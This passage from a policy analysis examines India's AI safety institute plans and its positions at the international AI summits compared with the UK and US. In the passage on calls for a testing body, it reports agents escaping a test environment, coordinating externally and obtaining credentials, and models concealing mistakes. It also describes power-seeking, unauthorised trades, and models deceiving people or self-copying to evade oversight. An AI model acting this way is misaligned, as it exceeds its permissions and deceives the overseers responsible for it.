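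National security fits her contrast poorly. Defence planners spend much of their time on hypothetical scenarios, because waiting for the real event would be disastrous. An AI-assisted attack on the payment system would be a national security risk, even though India has not had one on a national scale. Of the thirteen projects, the one on explainable AI for security probably comes closest to national security, and its lead partner, DIAT Pune, is a defence institute. Dahiya may have meant only that the institute should not spend time on science fiction. If she meant that it should ignore harms that have not happened yet, that conflicts with including national security on her list.

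The national guidelines do little to widen the scope, at least as the government describes them. Press Information Bureau (2025) lists bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the risks, but not loss of control. However, according to the release, the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, which leaves room for more caution.

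ASTRA, a database of AI risks in India, offers a broader list from outside the government. Researchers at Ashoka University built it with the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit organisation, and presented it at the Delhi summit. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into 37 classes, based so far on education and lending. Most are near-term harms, such as a credit model that treats upper-caste spending habits as the mark of a reliable borrower. The database also counts missed benefits as risks, much as Singh counted exclusion as a harm. An example would be a farming tool that helps large landowners but fails smallholders with poor connections.

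One of the 37 classes is dangerous capabilities, and the example is a model that gives non-experts instructions for making harmful biological compounds. The authors exclude "existential or catastrophic risks that remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape", including a superintelligent system escaping human oversight. They say these possibilities deserve serious inquiry but fall outside what India's public digital systems have experienced so far.

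Leaving out catastrophes is reasonable for a catalogue of documented harms, but it is hard to reconcile with how Aggarwal and colleagues describe risk. They note that past frequencies are a poor guide to AI failures, which are often rare and unexpected, and conclude that severity must be assessed even where probability cannot be. By that standard, the absence of a catastrophe from the Indian record is a weak reason to exclude them. Policymakers would be misusing ASTRA if they treated it as a complete list of AI risks.

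At the summit session, Anirban Sen, one of the paper's authors, went further than the paper. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* (2026), he said frontier risks were "mostly around power seeking", meaning that an AI system tries to gain influence or resources beyond what its task requires. His example was a trading firm whose unmonitored system began making large, loss-making trades without the firm's consent. This sounds more like a malfunction than an attempt to gain power, and the paper's 37 classes do not include power-seeking. His remarks show that some Indian researchers take rogue AI seriously, but they reveal little about the institute, which did not produce the database.

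### The British and American institutes

The three countries began with different ideas of what an institute is for. Britain set up its institute as a directorate inside government, and the American one concentrated on standards, as Chaudhuri noted in 2024. India placed its hub in a programme mainly for buying computing power and developing AI.

The institutes differ more in their work than in their legal status. Britain's institute has its own engineers, who build test environments and run frontier models in them, as in the hacking tests on OpenAI's models. The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. India's thirteen projects mostly produce tools for other people to use. A bank, a court or a health ministry might benefit more directly from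 these tools than from a report on whether a model can break into a simulated network. But no Indian project yet gives the government an independent judgement of a new frontier model.

Funding explains part of the gap. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money, roughly fifty times the Mission's safety budget. If the Mission spent that whole safety budget on the thirteen projects, each would get about 1.6 crore rupees (around 190,000 dollars). That could fund a small university team for a few years, but hardly a permanent staff of security engineers.

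### Calls for a testing body in 2026

In September 2026 a series of incidents drew more attention to the lack of independent testing. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour that month, including some in which models concealed mistakes.

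The ministry first responded that India had no reason to slow down. In Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026), unnamed ministry sources said that calls for a pause were mostly about frontier models, whereas Indian work was mostly on applications. They also said that the government was concerned about safety and that a duty to report such incidents already existed. Singh had reasoned in much the same way, and both arguments are weak because an Indian company can be the victim of a foreign agent.

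Two executives quoted by Business Standard disagreed about how far India should regulate AI. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, a testing company, wanted "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay an unsafe release, with voluntary standards for low-risk uses. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X said India was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", so a blanket law would burden start-ups. He favoured binding rules where companies use AI for hiring, credit, insurance or public services. Rules for the underlying models would be voluntary until an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale or a system caused widespread harm.

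Mangalwedhe also thought the immediate need was the ability to test AI systems independently. This would be useful under either scheme, because a regulator without testers would have to trust the developer's results, and a bank bound by strict lending rules would still need someone to check the model it had bought.

Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that would set an example for emerging economies. On 1 October, twenty months after Vaishnaw announced an AI safety institute, the same paper ran an opinion piece called *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Industry experts in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) wanted a mix of voluntary and binding measures designed for Indian problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

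Shrivastava gave the closest thing to an official reply on 7 October, when he said the Mission intended to add to its thirteen projects once the institute was formally constituted. He cited the Hugging Face incident and Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. He also objected to the United States and China settling safety rules between themselves. At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which is involved in two of the thirteen projects, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". The farming study might eventually provide a narrow benchmark.

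Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw said the next day that the "time has come" to regulate AI. He promised a consultation paper within a month, with deepfakes as a major focus, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The government had been moving this way since April, when Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that its new AI governance group was set to advocate a single legal framework that would also cover developers of large language models. By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry gave developments in advanced AI models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

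### How much of this was Singh's doing

Singh probably had less to do with the institute's structure than with its research. The consultation produced the agreement not to give the institute regulatory powers and the hub-and-spoke proposal, and writers outside government had similar ideas. His ministry ran the consultation, so he may have steered it, but Vaishnaw made the announcement and had authority over the plan.

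The choice of research was closer to Singh's own work, because the Mission's division invited the proposals and set the themes. It picked the first eight projects three months before he spoke in Mumbai about bias and deepfakes. The projects may reflect his views, or his speeches may have described what the Mission was already funding.

Lack of money and access is also only a partial explanation. India could not have copied the British institute on the Mission's safety budget, but anyone can pay to use a commercial model. For the price of one university project, a team could test whether the leading chatbots refuse requests for help with a biological weapon as reliably in Tamil or Marathi as in English. This work would draw on India's languages and bear directly on catastrophic risk. The Mission funded no such work under Singh. When Vaishnaw promised new rules six months after Singh's transfer,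 he too put deepfakes near the top of the list.

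## India at the AI summits, compared with the UK and the US

India took part in all four international AI summits and endorsed a declaration at each. At Bletchley and Seoul it signed warnings about catastrophic risk, but the declaration it put forward as host in Delhi contains no such warning. The table compares the main texts. Seoul has two rows because India signed only the ministers' statement.

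| Text | Frontier risk | Near-term harms | India | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Possible catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Support for safety research; no specific dangers | Digital divides, privacy, human rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; models evading human oversight | Privacy, exclusion, effects on vulnerable groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
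| Paris statement, February 2025 | Praise for earlier safety work; no specific dangers | Access, jobs, false information | Yes | No | No |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | Access and skills | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley addressed both kinds of risk in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They called matters such as fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted that countries might classify risks according to national circumstances, which left India free to put fraud and bias first at home.

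India did not take part in a smaller session there on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the UK, the US, eight other countries and the European Union as participants, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The same governments issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later, with an annex on the science of AI safety. Hosts usually decide whom to invite to a small meeting, so India's absence does not show that it disagreed.

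The next day in Seoul, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement that described the dangers in more detail than any other summit text. The Australian government published it with the leaders' texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers described models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

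A threshold of this kind depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer would need stronger safeguards even if nobody had been harmed. This is hard to reconcile with Singh's statement in October 2025 that India had chosen to regulate only harm. But the ministers accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations only for frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". India had none, so signing committed it to very little.

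### Paris, where the UK and the US refused to sign

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories promised to widen access to AI, study its effects on work and energy, and address risks to the integrity of information. They praised the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul, but set no thresholds and described no specific danger from frontier models. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, the statement was also weak on present harms, because its only action on work and energy was to set up "observatories" to study them.

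The UK and the US refused to sign the summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Americans reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The Biden administration had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but President Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

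Singh and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, co-chaired a working group on AI governance for the Paris summit, in which 29 states and 23 companies and other organisations met over seven months. In their joint *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, they warned of a "race to the bottom" in which the world loses sight of safety. They called for a "strong, inclusive global governance framework", but said governance could mean codes of conduct or shared standards as well as regulation. Their list of concerns included security and military use but not loss of control.

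A joint diplomatic text is weaker evidence of Singh's own opinions than an interview, but it fits what his prime minister said. The Wire reported that Narendra Modi also used the summit to call for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks.

### What the Delhi summit produced

The Delhi summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Singh told Swissnex that it drew more than 500,000 participants to over 500 sessions. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put attendance at 300,000 and called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

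Singh told Transformer that the summit had three goals: to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, particularly in the Global South. Seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, prepared the results. One covered safe and trusted AI, though safety was not among Singh's three goals. The others covered skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

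The safety group created the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests, tools and good practices meant especially for countries with few resources. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the group with colleagues from Brazil and Japan. In Nidhi Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, he said that governments had not committed enough money for the Commons to develop anything itself, so for now it would gather other people's work.

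The group also produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. The note lists issues that a national policy should address and leaves the decisions to each government. Before the summit, Transformer had reported that the group was planning a "global governance framework for AI", but Ravindran said the note was neither a framework nor a policy document. He said almost none of its supporters would have backed it if it had been prescriptive.

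Singh had also wanted AI companies to share usage data with governments, and he got a version of this in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. The findings were meant to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The companies also promised better testing across languages and cultures. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. Ravindran reported that two companies, which he did not name, declined to sign. He also said the organisers had kept the promises "lightweight".

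At Seoul, by comparison, frontier developers had made commitments on safety testing. TIME noted that the Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. Usage figures could show an Indian labour ministry which occupations are adopting AI fastest, but not what a model could help an attacker do if no attacker has used it yet. Transformer doubted that the figures would be useful even for planning jobs policy, because retraining would be "a drop in the bucket" if AI keeps advancing at the pace many expect.

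The governments' own declaration is voluntary throughout. They called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". But the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the text, and neither do bias, deepfakes or fraud. Most of it concerns access to computing power, skills and useful applications. If exclusion counts as a harm, as it did for Singh, the declaration covers one near-term harm at length and barely covers the others.

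Singh told Swissnex that 92 countries had endorsed it. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, but two of them, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), are organisations. So 90 countries endorsed it, including India, the UK, the US, China and Russia.

The total also grew after the summit. Vaishnaw first announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. Colombia probably joined last, since it is missing from an earlier list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

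India delayed the text for a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). Getting the US, China, Russia and Iran to sign the same text was a diplomatic success, as Singh said, but it probably also helps explain why the text requires so little of its signatories.

### The dispute over safety at Delhi

Before the summit, Transformer argued that India risked wasting a crucial moment by trying to cover everything. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told the publication he was "a bit worried" that the broader agenda would dilute what Bletchley had started. He said a good consultant would advise pushing one thing, or perhaps two, instead of seven chakras. When Transformer asked Singh about the lack of focus, he said he did not know why people would say that and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive".

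Lucia Velasco, a researcher affiliated with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, offered a way to keep both aims. She and her co-authors had proposed that a small group of leading countries and companies deal with advanced AI, while a larger forum worked on using AI in the public interest. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it. A small group could agree on more, but it might also leave India out of talks about models that could attack its banks, much as the testing session at Bletchley had left it out.

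Ravindran rejected the claim that Delhi had sidelined safety. According to the notes to his podcast, more than 60 per cent of the summit's events and discussions focused on safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. In the transcript, he gave the figure less firmly ("more than 60 percent, I would say") and included access among the subjects. Critics thought access had displaced safety, so counting access as safety assumes the point in dispute.

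Sixty per cent of 500 sessions is 300, which suggests that trust, in a broad sense, was a common subject at the summit. The figure does not show how much attention catastrophic risk received, because it would be the same whether 200 of those sessions dealt with frontier models or only five did. The number of panels also does not show what governments agreed to do.

He argued more persuasively that opening the conversation with existential risk was the wrong approach in countries where AI might improve basic health care and schooling. That is sensible advice for anyone trying to interest a health minister in AI safety, but it doesn't explain why the governments left risk out of the text they issued at the end. By June, Ravindran was calling frontier models' new hacking abilities "alarming" if India failed to act quickly, and he regretted that India had to rely on another country's model to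 find flaws in its own software.

Other critics thought the summit had also neglected near-term harms. Free Malaysia Today reported that Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the lack of a meaningful declaration. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reported that Amnesty International was concerned about surveillance and weak protection of human rights. These groups would have had much less to complain about if India had given up work on frontier risk in return for firm promises on surveillance or biased systems.

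### How the three governments differ

India differs from the UK mainly over which risks deserve scarce experts and money. Britain still centres its safety work on frontier models. It released the latest International AI Safety Report shortly before the Delhi summit, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented it, and its institute has kept testing new models for hacking ability. India's government has funded nothing comparable.

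The UK's signature on the Delhi declaration is weak evidence of its policy. The UK refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the statement contained too little on national security, and the Delhi declaration contains no more. British officials may have decided that signing a voluntary declaration had no downside.

India and the US disagree about who should make the rules for AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Delhi. Singh and Verdier had called for a global framework a year earlier, and the German broadcaster DW observed that India still wanted a say in the terms on which others build and deploy AI. On this point India is closer to Britain, which complained that the Paris statement did not make global governance clear enough.

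India and the US were much closer on domestic regulation, at least in February 2026. They signed a bilateral declaration in Delhi that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Brookings suggested that the US could also endorse the wider Delhi declaration because everything in it was voluntary.

However, India and the US left the Bletchley agenda for different reasons. The US has the leading companies and wants to sell their products without foreign bodies limiting them. At the summit Kratsios offered American chips, cloud services and models to countries that want more control over their own AI. India was worried about being left without the technology, or having to take it on somebody else's terms. The US also kept its testing institute, which had access to the leading companies, while India could only ask them for help.

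India's order of priorities is common among governments. Brookings reported that in the consultations before an international dialogue on AI in summer 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

### The calls to slow frontier AI

In September 2026, more than five months after Singh left MeitY, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown so that people could better understand the risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

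At about the same time, India was hosting another summit for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia and China. Mithun MK (2026) wrote in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the leaders' declaration supported access, safety and international cooperation but proposed no restraint on frontier AI development. He wanted India to support a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree on capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt. He also warned that American and Chinese companies must not use a pause to preserve their lead.

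MK was sceptical of predictions of extinction and thought no government should base policy on one researcher's worst case. But he argued that governments should not wait for the worst case before acting, when AI systems were already failing repeatedly. This is a good answer to Singh's remark that the worst had not come true, because it holds even if the worst is unlikely.

Other Indian opinion was divided. The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought that wider adoption of AI and its consequences were a more immediate concern for a country not yet developing the most advanced AI.

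The government does not appear to have taken a formal position on a slowdown. It came closest in September, when ministry sources said that a pause mostly concerned frontier models. That comment is hard to reconcile with the objection by Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission to the US and China settling safety rules between themselves, because a government that treats frontier safety as other countries' business has a weak claim to join their negotiations. Supporting MK's capability thresholds would strengthen India's claim without requiring a new policy, since India agreed at Seoul in 2024 to help define them.
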